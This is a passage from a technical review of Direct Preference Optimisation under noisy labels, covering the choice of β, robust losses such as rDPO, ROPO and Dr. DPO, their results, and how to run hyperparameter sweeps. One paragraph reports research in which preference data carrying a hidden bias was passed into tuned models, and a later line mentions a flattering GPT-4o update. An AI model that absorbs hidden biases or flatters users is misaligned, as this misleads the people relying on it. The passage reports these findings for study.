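None of the studies isolates these differences, so any explanation is an inference.

The range of β tested probably matters most. The lowest β that Gao, Alon and Metzler tested was 0.5, five times the usual value, and their tuned model beat the starting model even at 45% noise. They saw little sign of overoptimisation, which a higher β is meant to prevent, so raising β mainly held back useful learning. Ye and colleagues saw the worst damage at low values of β, and Gao, Alon and Metzler might have found a similar decline if they had also tried 0.01.

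Noise itself also weakens tuning when mistakes average out. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows, as earlier analyses did, that with enough labels, β times the margin m settles at the log-odds of the noisy label. To produce 20% stochastic noise on Reddit summaries, Gao, Alon and Metzler divided the gap between gold scores by 0.9, and for 40% noise they divided it by 3.9. At β = 0.5, a gap of 1 then gives a margin of 2.2 at the lower noise rate and only 0.5 at the higher one. The added noise already makes tuning about four times weaker, and a higher β would weaken it further. Kruzhilov's formula recommends a lower β in this situation.

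The Gemma judge's errors are less likely to average out. Ye and colleagues describe them as systematic, because they come from faulty reasoning. If the judge rates a wrong method highly, it will do so on every problem and in every round. Training with two losses designed to tolerate random flips gave little or no protection, ending at 35.3% and 33.9% after four rounds, against 34.1% for ordinary DPO. The judge was also built from the same pretrained model that wrote the flawed demonstrations, so it may have rated highly the same mistakes that the starting model had learned.

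The kind of noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Coste and colleagues saw clear overoptimisation with random flips, and a strong KL penalty prevented it in their reinforcement learning runs. Random errors can do harm if the model moves far enough from its starting point, and systematic errors probably do harm sooner. Testing this would require training the same starting model on each kind of error, over the same wide range of β.

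More recent experiments suggest that the best β also depends on the task. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO did best near β = 0.02 on a set of benchmarks and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, whereas the model that judged its own answers needed β = 5. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a team tuned a model on 299 filtered pairs to detect polarising text. Nine values of β from 0.1 to 0.5 gave F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) between 0.807 and 0.814. The lowest is below the starting model's 0.810, although the paper claims that all nine beat it. Ten epochs on a similar set of 260 pairs brought the score down to 0.651, so the number of epochs mattered far more than β within this range.

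Changing the labels can also work better than raising β. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), models tuned on individual annotators' preferences at β = 0.1 exaggerated the annotators' differences, with a disagreement rate of 93.9%. Raising β to 0.5 reduced the rate to 72.5%. Adding preference pairs that reflected the whole group's judgement reduced it to 34.5% and gave the highest accuracy in the comparison.

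A higher β can make a model learn more of an unwanted bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes models tuned on selected preference pairs that carried a hidden bias. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made the models learn more of the bias, and their accuracy on new pairs also improved. At 0.64 they learned less of it, and at 0.02 or below they either became incoherent or hardly learned it. A moderate penalty may keep a model coherent long enough to learn whatever the labels have in common, including a bias.

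## Correcting for noise in the loss or in the data

Raising β weakens the influence of every label, including the correct ones. Developers can instead change how the loss treats labels that may be wrong, or change the labels themselves, so that the model can still learn strongly from the correct ones.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), who also developed β-DPO, found in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* that changing β alone doesn't correct for flipped labels. They tuned GPT-2-large to write film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. With 40% of labels flipped, the model earned a lower reward than one tuned on the original labels, and lowering β didn't close the gap. Lowering β did help when the labels were intact but the starting model had learned from poor examples. A low β lets a model move away from a bad starting point, but it doesn't stop the model from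 learning the wrong preferences from flipped labels.

### Where each loss has its minimum

Let L(m) = −log σ(βm) be the DPO loss on a pair with margin m. Flipping the label reverses the sign of the margin, so the loss under the opposite label is L(−m). Three alternatives to DPO are:

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

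$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed cDPO (conservative DPO) in 2023. It applies label smoothing, which counts each label as mostly a vote for the chosen answer and partly a vote for the rejected one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced rDPO (robust DPO), which subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it as cDPO does. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, a loss with a finite target.

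The subtraction in rDPO cancels the flips on average. If the true label gives a loss of L(m), the recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. The average rDPO loss is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(m)-\varepsilon L(-m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(-m)-\varepsilon L(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m)$$

because the L(−m) terms cancel and (1−ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε.

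Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A 90% of the time, but random flips reverse 25% of the labels. Then 70% of the recorded labels favour A. cDPO changes A's effective share of the labels to 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 60%. rDPO changes it to (0.75 × 0.70 − 0.25 × 0.30)/0.5, which restores the original 90%. The table gives the value of βm that minimises each loss, and dividing it by β gives the margin.

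| Loss | Many labels on the pair | One label on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without any flips | 2.20 | No minimum |
| DPO | 0.85 | No minimum |
| cDPO | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| rDPO | 2.20 | No minimum |
| IPO | 0.20 | 0.50 |

cDPO shrinks the learned preference and rDPO enlarges it, although both are meant to correct for noise. When a pair has many labels, the flipped ones have already shrunk the preference, and cDPO's label smoothing shrinks it further. Smoothing is more useful when there is only one label, because DPO's loss then has no finite minimum. The smoothed loss has its minimum at a reward margin of ln((1−ε)/ε), which is exactly the evidence that one label with error rate ε provides.

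rDPO is the better correction when labelling mistakes average out, and cDPO is better when the model could memorise individual labels. Most preference datasets fall between these cases. Each pair has only one label, which the model could memorise, but similar pairs affect the same parameters, so mistakes can partly average out.

IPO needs no estimate of ε. On a single label it stops where cDPO would stop with an ε of 38%, so it is very conservative at a given β. IPO limits overfitting, but it doesn't undo the noise, because with many labels random flips multiply its target by 1 − 2ε. A smoothed version, cIPO, multiplies the target by 1 − 2ε again.

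The same β can also give IPO different target margins in different papers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) writes the loss with βm in place of m, which at β = 0.1 would make the target margin 50 instead of 5.

### What the unbiased loss costs

rDPO is right on average but erratic on individual labels. From the variance that Chowdhury and colleagues derive, the standard deviation of the loss on one randomly flipped label is

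$$\beta|m|\,\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At βm = 2, the standard deviation of rDPO's loss on a single pair, caused by random label flips, is 0.75 for a noise rate of 10%, 1.73 for 25% and 4.90 for 40%. The noise-free loss that rDPO estimates is only 0.13.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the tuned model's parameters for log-linear models, a simplified class in which only the last layer's weights change. With n pairs and d parameters, the error is at most of order

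$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Keeping this bound constant takes about 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% noise as with no noise, 4 times as many at 25%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

The correction can also fail when a pair has few labels. Suppose the pair above has ten. If seven favour A, rDPO recovers the 90% preference. If eight do, the corrected share is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.5 = 110%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the loss has no minimum. There is a 38% chance that eight or more of the ten labels favour A.

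On a pair with one label, rDPO keeps pushing the model towards that label however large the margin becomes. With ε = 0.25, the weight of this push starts at 1.0, twice DPO's, and falls only to 0.5 as the margin grows, whereas DPO's falls to zero. If the model can memorise individual labels, rDPO encourages it to do so more than DPO does.

Developers also need to know ε. The next table shows what happens in the same example if the true noise rate is 25% but they assume a different rate.

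| Assumed noise rate | Corrected preference for A | βm at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 25% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 100% | No minimum |

Guessing the flip rate ε too low leaves some of the noise in place, while guessing it even slightly too high removes the limit on the margin. Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theory but propose choosing it by cross-validation. This can work even when validation labels are randomly flipped, because a model that ranks a share a of pairs correctly agrees with ε + (1−2ε)a of the noisy labels, so a more accurate model still scores higher. But earlier experiments showed that the model that ranks pairs best doesn't always write the best answers.

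Another loss in the same paper avoids some of these problems. It keeps the DPO model but adds the flips to its prediction:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\beta m)\big]$$

With many labels, this loss has its minimum in the right place, although Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that its average value differs from that of the noise-free DPO loss. When σ(βm) is 0.9, the formula predicts that 70% of noisy labels will favour A, which matches the data, so βm again settles at 2.20. The push on a single label also fades. Like rDPO, this loss needs a good estimate of ε.

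### Discounting labels that the model contradicts

The noise-modelling loss also gives little weight to labels to which the model assigns very low probability, treating them as probable flips. Two other methods do the same without an estimate of ε.

Liang and colleagues' ROPO (robust preference optimisation) uses a loss based on 1 − σ(βm). For any margin m, the values of this term under a label and under the opposite label add up to one. Flipping labels at random with probability ε therefore changes the average loss from ℓ to ε + (1−2ε)ℓ, and the same model minimises both whenever ε is below one half.

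The weights below show how strongly a single label pushes the margin under each loss, with ε = 0.25 where the loss uses it. At βm = −3, the model implies a 95% chance that the label is wrong.

| Loss | βm = −3 | βm = 0 | βm = 1.1 | βm = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Noise-modelling loss | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
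| ROPO's loss | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO all give the most gradient weight to the labels that the model rates least probable, while ROPO's loss gives the most weight to pairs where the model rates either response about equally likely to be preferred.

The drawback of this protection is that ROPO's loss doesn't account for how strong a preference is. With many labels, its minimum is at an infinite margin for whichever answer has the majority, even if the split is 55 to 45. Liang and colleagues usually add a small multiple of the DPO loss, which makes that margin finite. The *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* experiments use weights of 2 for ROPO's loss and 0.1 for DPO's. With these weights, βm settles at about 3.3 in the 70/30 example, well above the noise-free 2.20.

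Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO), reweights the pairs in each batch:

$$L_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\text{batch average of } \sigma(\beta m)^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

This method multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(βm)^{1/β′} and divides by the batch average of that quantity. Wu and colleagues give an example of two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0 under the model. At β′ = 0.1, the extra weights are about 2 and 0, so the second pair has almost no effect. At the default of β′ = 1, they are 1.42 and 0.58. As β′ grows, the method approaches ordinary DPO. The weights favour the labels to which the model already assigns the highest likelihood, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case.

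At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the batch's average σ(βm), while ROPO's loss on its own is one minus the same average. Although the two methods come from quite different theories, their gradients for a given batch and β therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size.

ROPO and Dr. DPO both discount a correct label when the starting model is confidently wrong, because the label then looks like a flipped one. HyPO does the opposite and pushes harder on pairs that the starting model ranks contrary to their labels. Which approach works better depends on whether the labels or the model are right more often when they disagree, and none of the three losses measures that.

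Liang and colleagues also remove suspect data. Their full method alternates between training the model and dropping the pairs with the highest loss, then samples new answers to the dropped prompts so that those prompts can still be used. They argue that DPO's loss is a poor basis for this kind of filter. If 30% of labels are flipped and careful annotators prefer the better answer 60% of the time, the model's implied preferences must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before correct labels are sure to have a lower loss than flipped ones. A model partway through training is unlikely to be that close.

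### Labels that express confidence or change during training

Another approach is to replace the yes-or-no label with a soft label p̂, an estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is better. It could come from several annotators' votes or from a language-model judge's confidence. cDPO can use such a label by setting 1 − ε to p̂. GDPO, the method in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, puts it inside the logistic function:

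$$L_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat p-1)\,m\big)$$

If p̂ is 0.5, the pair has no effect under GDPO, but cDPO pulls its margin back to zero, which could undo something useful the model has learned from other pairs. If p̂ is 0.55, cDPO's loss is lowest at βm = 0.20, while GDPO's gradient starts at a tenth of DPO's.

GDPO is in effect DPO with a different β for each pair. Like SP²DPO, it limits the influence of uncertain pairs through weak updates early in training, but in a very long run those pairs could end up with the largest margins.

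Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER-DL changes the labels during training, moving each one gradually towards the preference that the current model implies. The gradient depends on the gap between the label and that preference, so it shrinks as the gap closes. This is meant to happen quickly for labels with little support in the data, before they have moved the model far.

In a simplified calculation, suppose the model's probability for the chosen answer starts at 50%, the label starts at 100%, and each moves towards the other at a rate proportional to the gap. If the model moves nine times as fast as the label, because many similar pairs support the label, they meet at 95%. If the label moves nine times as fast, they meet at 55%. The label's faster movement would protect a good starting model from the lone unlucky comparison in the three-answer example, but it would also reduce the effect of a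 lone label that was right.

### Results with flipped labels

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* tests soft labels on everyday planning tasks, such as going to see a film. The training data contain about 60,000 pairs, each with a plan by a person and one by the language model PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L also supplied the soft labels and judged the results. The table gives the share of 861 test tasks on which the judge preferred the tuned model's plan to PaLM 2-L's:

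| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Smoothing did worse than plain DPO at every noise rate, including zero. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good answers. The cDPO results support that explanation, because cDPO had the best average accuracy at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer but wrote worse plans than DPO.

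Under-optimisation is a simpler explanation. Most soft labels in this dataset were between 0.7 and 0.9, so cDPO's loss on those pairs was lowest at a βm between 0.85 and 2.20. DPO's margins could keep growing. The experiment used β = 0.1 for both methods. A lower β would have allowed cDPO larger margins, but the paper reports a search over β only for DPO and GDPO.

GDPO had the highest win rate at every noise rate, but it was no more robust to noise than DPO. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered GDPO's win rate by 4.4 points and DPO's by 3.6. GDPO's lead over DPO was only one or two points, and each win rate came from a single training run and had a standard error of about 1.3 points.

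Wu and colleagues compared several losses on HH-RLHF using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and β = 0.1. These are the shares of test pairs that each tuned model ranked correctly:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

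Smoothing made almost no difference to accuracy. rDPO gained one to two points and Dr. DPO about three to four. Dr. DPO's advantage was 2.6 points with no added flips and 3.6 points with 40%, so most of it doesn't depend on the added noise.

The win rates against the dataset's chosen answers are harder to interpret. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO fell from 54.4% to 49.0% and cDPO from 51.5% to 45.7%, but Dr. DPO rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the rise. Wrong labels can't have taught the model anything useful about which answers are better, but they may have weakened the tuning and prevented some overoptimisation. The difference may also be chance variation between runs. In a second evaluation at a higher sampling temperature, Dr. DPO again did better with the flipped labels (56.7%) than without them (53.6%).

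Liang and colleagues tested ROPO's loss without the filtering step on Reddit summaries. They tuned a GPT-J model with 6 billion parameters and had another language model, Qwen-Max, compare its summaries with the starting model's:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | IPO | cIPO | ROPO's loss with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 69.7% | 59.9% | 52.9% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 58.6% | 56.1% | 40.9% | 71.9% | 82.2% |
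| 20% | 58.9% | 52.0% | 45.3% | 65.7% | 79.4% |
| 40% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 41.1% | 53.2% | 71.2% |

These results strongly favour ROPO. In a small human check, people preferred its summaries to DPO's on 71 of 100 posts when the training labels had no added flips, and on 80 of 100 when 40% of the labels were flipped. But the other columns suggest that the runs were unstable. cIPO's win rate was 19 points higher with 10% of the labels flipped than with no added flips. The judge compared more than 4,000 summaries, so sampling error in the evaluation can't explain such a large difference.

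On HH-RLHF, ROPO had much less to correct because flipping labels did not lower DPO's win rate, which was 58.3% with no added flips and 59.2% with 40% of labels flipped. ROPO's win rates were 61.9% and 60.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that their starting model had little room to improve because it had already learned from the chosen answers. A later version of the method, with filtering and new answers, reportedly loses at most 4% in win rate with 40% of labels flipped, on 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Llama 2 models.

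### Errors that aren't random flips

Nearly all of these comparisons flip each pair's label at random with the same probability, which is the kind of noise the methods assume. Real annotation errors are often uneven or biased.

When error rates are uneven, rDPO can correct by the wrong amount even if developers know the average rate exactly. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 5% of labels flipped, and half are hard, with 45% flipped, so the average is 25%. If careful annotators prefer the better answer 99% of the time on an easy pair, 94% of the recorded labels favour it. Correcting for 25% noise is far too strong here and raises that share to 138%, so the loss has no minimum. The same correction is far too weak on a hard pair with a true preference of 70%, where it raises the recorded share only from 52% to 54%.

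Giving each pair its own ε would solve this in principle, but it requires estimating each one. Annotators' agreement or a judge's confidence can help, as in the filters used by Ye and colleagues and by Gao, Alon and Metzler. These estimates fail when every annotator confidently makes the same mistake.

Bias is worse for rDPO because it can look exactly like the noise that the method corrects. Suppose A is concise and better, but 70% of annotators choose B because it is longer. With an assumed ε of 25%, rDPO treats this as a 90% preference for B and pushes βm to 2.20 in favour of the worse answer, whereas plain DPO would stop at 0.85.

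ROPO and Dr. DPO could also amplify a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. A model can learn this preference early in training because it's a simple pattern that many labels share. The loss then discounts labels that correctly favour a short answer, because they contradict the model. Whether this happens in practice probably depends on how much of the bias the starting model already has.

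Some experiments have used noise that nobody injected:

| Method | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO and Dr. DPO | HH-RLHF's original labels | Win rates of 52.2% and 56.7%, against 54.4% for DPO |
| Dr. DPO | Reddit summary comparisons | Win rate of 62.4%, against 45.1% for DPO |
| ROPO | Reddit labels plus 80,000 pairs labelled by Qwen-Max | Win rate rose from 82.3% to 86.6%; DPO's rose from 73.2% to 78.4% |
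| cDPO and GDPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together, with soft labels from PaLM 2-L | Helpfulness win rates of 72.7% and 74.1%, against 71.6% for DPO |

Wu et al. and Liang et al. both take their gains on unaltered datasets as a sign that the original labels contain noise. The labels surely do, but the gains aren't good evidence of it, because a new loss also changes how far training moves the model, which can help or hurt even when every label is right. On HH-RLHF's original labels, for example, rDPO ranked more pairs correctly than DPO but had a lower win rate.

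The Qwen-Max experiment comes closest to a direct test because it adds labels with a language model's natural errors. DPO gained 5.1 points from the extra data and ROPO gained 4.3, so ROPO's loss showed no particular advantage in handling those errors, although it stayed ahead overall. Qwen-Max also judged the results, so the evaluation would have counted any bias it had as quality. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* has the same limitation with PaLM 2-L. People agreed with that model on 81% of the plans they checked, and the evaluation can't detect harm from the other 19%.

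In the last row of the table, the noise comes more from conflicting goals than from labeling mistakes. Helpfulness labels favor detailed answers, while harmlessness labels often favor short refusals. Smoothing did slightly better than DPO on both goals in this experiment, though it did worse on the planning tasks. Limiting the margin may be more useful when the labels reflect conflicting goals.

In their maths experiments, Ye and colleagues checked answers directly, which avoids relying on a biased judge. Two losses designed for randomly flipped labels gave little or no protection there against a small model's systematic errors.

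## Choosing and checking the strength in practice

No formula gives the right tuning strength in advance, so developers have to search for it. They tune the same starting model several times with different settings (a sweep), save copies of each model during training (checkpoints) and compare the results.

### Running a sweep

β, the learning rate and the length of training all affect how far the model moves, so adjusting them one at a time can miss the best combination. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction* is an example of the simpler approach. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) first varies the learning rate with β fixed at 0.2, then varies β at the best learning rate. It settles on 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.2, and the differences were modest. If a different β had needed a different learning rate, this order would have missed it.

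A small grid of settings is safer, such as three values of β and three learning rates. That takes nine training runs, and saving four checkpoints from each gives 36 candidates without more training. Developers then compare the candidates' answers to prompts that weren't in the training data, using careful annotators or a judge they have checked against them.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran grids like this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best DPO setting scored 176 Elo points above the starting model, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The worst setting scored 295 points below the best, or roughly 119 below the starting model, and would lose to the starting model about two times in three. Every run used the same data, so whether tuning helped or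 did harm depended only on the settings.

Picking the run with the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked badly, though it takes little compute. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice from 0 (the best setting in the grid) to 1 (the worst). Choosing by validation loss scored 0.62 on average for chat quality, and for the smallest model it picked the worst setting. Losses at different values of β aren't comparable, but even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and good overall results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model's size.

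Developers also have to decide what they want the model to be good at. The rankings of the settings were broadly similar across four chat benchmarks, all scored by language-model judges, but had little in common across seven tests with fixed answers, in subjects such as maths and science. The 4-billion-parameter model had the best chat quality at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ but did best on the fixed-answer tests at 2 × 10⁻⁶, five times higher.

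Replacing the judge with a different language model barely changed the chat rankings for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). For the smallest model, the two judges tended to disagree (−0.27), perhaps because its answers differed too little between settings. High agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

### Saving computation

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* advises starting every big model with a small ablation, a test run that uses little compute and changes one thing at a time. For DPO, shortening the run seems better than shrinking the model. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine settings by performance at each model size. The rankings for the two smallest models agreed with each other but correlated negatively with those for the three largest, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.13.

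Early checkpoints of the target model were more informative. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 for the smallest model and 0.63 for the largest. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at this point also finished first, whereas the setting chosen on the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine. A correlation of 0.63 is high enough to rule out weak settings but too low to identify the best one.

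Settings didn't carry over between datasets either. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on one preference dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these reversals. On Dolci, the best overall setting at every model size had a β of 0.01, the lowest value tested. The real optimum may be lower still, so a result like this is a reason to extend the grid.

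### Signs of tuning too strongly or too weakly

Some measurements are available during training, and others require new answers from the model:

| Sign | Too strong | Too weak | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | Keeps rising while the win rate falls | Close to zero | The safe level differs between methods, and a bad starting model may need a large change |
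| Average margin on training pairs | Very large | Close to zero | It grows on wrong labels too, and a lower β usually makes it larger |
| Share of training pairs with a positive margin | Above 1 − ε | Close to 50% | The noise rate ε is usually a guess |
| Share of held-out pairs with a positive margin | Falls | Close to 50% | It can rise while the answers get worse |
| Trusted win rate against the starting model | Lower than at an earlier checkpoint | Close to 50% | It is also near 50% if the labels are uninformative |
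| Answer length | Rises without a gain in length-adjusted win rate | Unchanged | Some tasks need longer answers |
| Scores on unrelated skills | Fall | Unchanged | Small changes may be chance |

The trusted win rate deserves the most weight because it is the only sign in the table that directly measures whether the answers improved. The others help explain a disappointing win rate.

The third sign follows from the definition of the noise rate. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, a model that has learned only the true preferences will agree with about 75% of the labels. A model that agrees with 90% of its training labels must have memorised many of the mistakes. It can't memorise the labels of held-out pairs, so its accuracy on them has a ceiling of about 75%, and a score of 72% may be excellent.

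When checking unrelated skills, developers need to know how much a score varies when they repeat the test. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives typical standard deviations across repeated runs of about 1.5 points on GPQA (hard science questions), 1.2 on AlpacaEval, and 0.2 on MMLU (general knowledge). A one-point drop is therefore probably real on MMLU but could easily be noise on GPQA.

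### How noise distorts the choice

The comparisons that developers use to choose the tuning strength can be as noisy as the ones they train on. Suppose careful annotators would prefer the tuned model's answers 60% of the time, but the validation annotators make random mistakes on 25% of comparisons. The tuned model then appears to win 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%.

The smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. With n comparisons, the standard deviation of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n. For an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level, the gap d between the true win rate and 50% has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Solving d = 2.8 × 0.5/√n for n gives

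$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.4}{d}\right)^2$$

A gap of 0.10 requires about 195 comparisons and a gap of 0.05 about 780. Random mistakes at rate ε multiply the gap by 1 − 2ε, as they do for any preference, so the number required becomes

$$n_{\text{noisy}} \approx \left(\frac{1.4}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,d}\right)^2 = \frac{n}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

| Mistakes in validation | Comparisons to detect a true win rate of 60% | Comparisons to detect a true win rate of 55% |
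|---|---|---|
| None | 195 | 780 |
| 10% | 305 | 1,225 |
| 25% | 780 | 3,140 |
| 40% | 4,900 | 19,600 |

At 25% noise, one perfect comparison is worth four noisy ones. A comparison by a careful annotator who errs 5% of the time is worth about three, so careful validation is cheaper unless each comparison costs more than about three times as much as a noisy one.

A small, careful validation set may also be worth more than extra training labels. Suppose a team has 60,000 noisy training pairs and can afford 600 careful labels. Adding them to the training data would increase it by 1% and probably change the model very little. Used for validation, 600 careful comparisons can detect a true win rate as low as about 56%. With 25% noise in those comparisons, the lowest detectable rate rises to about 61%. In the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the win rate against the starting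 model ranged from about a third to nearly three quarters depending on the settings, so choosing them well can matter far more than adding 1% more data.

This calculation covers only random mistakes. A larger validation set doesn't remove a bias that the validators share. For example, the small group of users who tested OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like the model.

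Comparing many settings also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 16 settings all have a true win rate of 55% and developers test each on 200 comparisons. The standard error is 3.5 points, and the highest of the 16 results will be about 1.8 standard errors too high on average, so the apparent winner scores about 61%. Developers can get an unbiased estimate by testing the winner again on prompts they didn't use to choose it.

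### What open recipes chose

The *Olmo 3* team tuned their models with a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length in tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

They used a β of 5 and one epoch throughout. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct model answers directly:

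| Model | Learning rate | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion parameters | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 150,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 200,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion parameters | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 260,000 |

The β values in length-normalised DPO and ordinary DPO aren't directly comparable, so a β of 5 in the first is not fifty times as cautious as the usual 0.1 in the second. If both answers have T tokens, the length-normalised loss is ordinary DPO with a coefficient of β/T. A β of 5 is then equivalent to 0.025 for answers of 200 tokens and 0.0005 for reasoning of 10,000 tokens. If the two answers differ in length, no single β in ordinary DPO gives the same loss.

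*Olmo 3* reports that performance rose to a peak that depended on the task and then declined with further tuning, so the team varied the learning rate and the number of pairs. With a single epoch, fewer pairs also mean fewer updates, so the dataset's size determines when training stops.

Label noise probably wasn't the main cause of that decline. For most pairs, the team took the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The larger model's answer must usually be better, so few labels should be wrong. But the larger model also wrote longer answers, and models tuned on such pairs became wordier. For the Instruct model, the team kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They tried several such limits and chose the final checkpoint by looking at scores, length and the answers themselves.

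Even carefully chosen settings lowered some scores. Preference tuning raised the Instruct model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.8% to 43.3%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 20.0% to 18.8%. The larger Think model's win rate rose from 69.1% to 78.6%, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell from 83.9% to 80.6%. Reinforcement learning later raised the IFEval score to 89.0%, so a drop in one skill may be acceptable if a later stage of training can repair it.

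*GroupDPO* (2026) reports a sweep that started from an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. Its method learns from groups of eight answers instead of pairs, so its values of β don't carry over to ordinary DPO either. These are average scores on six maths tests, from runs with an extra likelihood term in the loss:

| β | Earlier checkpoint | Step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 (step 500) | 46.5 |
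| 5 | 50.7 (step 600) | 47.2 |
| 10 | 51.2 (step 600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | 51.1 (step 1,100) | 49.6 |

At the earlier checkpoints, β made almost no difference. By step 1,139, runs with a low β had lost three or four points, while runs with a high β had lost one or two. Keeping earlier checkpoints can therefore partly make up for a badly chosen β. Without the extra term, a run at β = 2 scored 38.2 after 200 steps and zero at step 1,139. The small differences may not be meaningful, because the score at β = 15 dropped 1.5 points in only 39 steps, and that drop may be mostly chance.

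Tuning can also be too weak. For its baselines, *GAW-PO* followed the Olmo 3 Instruct recipe for most settings but used ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The model didn't learn with SimPO at the published learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the researchers doubled it. For KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, they kept the rate at 10⁻⁶ because higher rates make training worse.

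Published defaults are therefore only starting points. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's training service, suggests a β of 0.1 and a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The top of that range is more than a hundred times the rate for the Olmo 3 Think models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tries β values of 5 and 10, with a different range of learning rates for each dataset.

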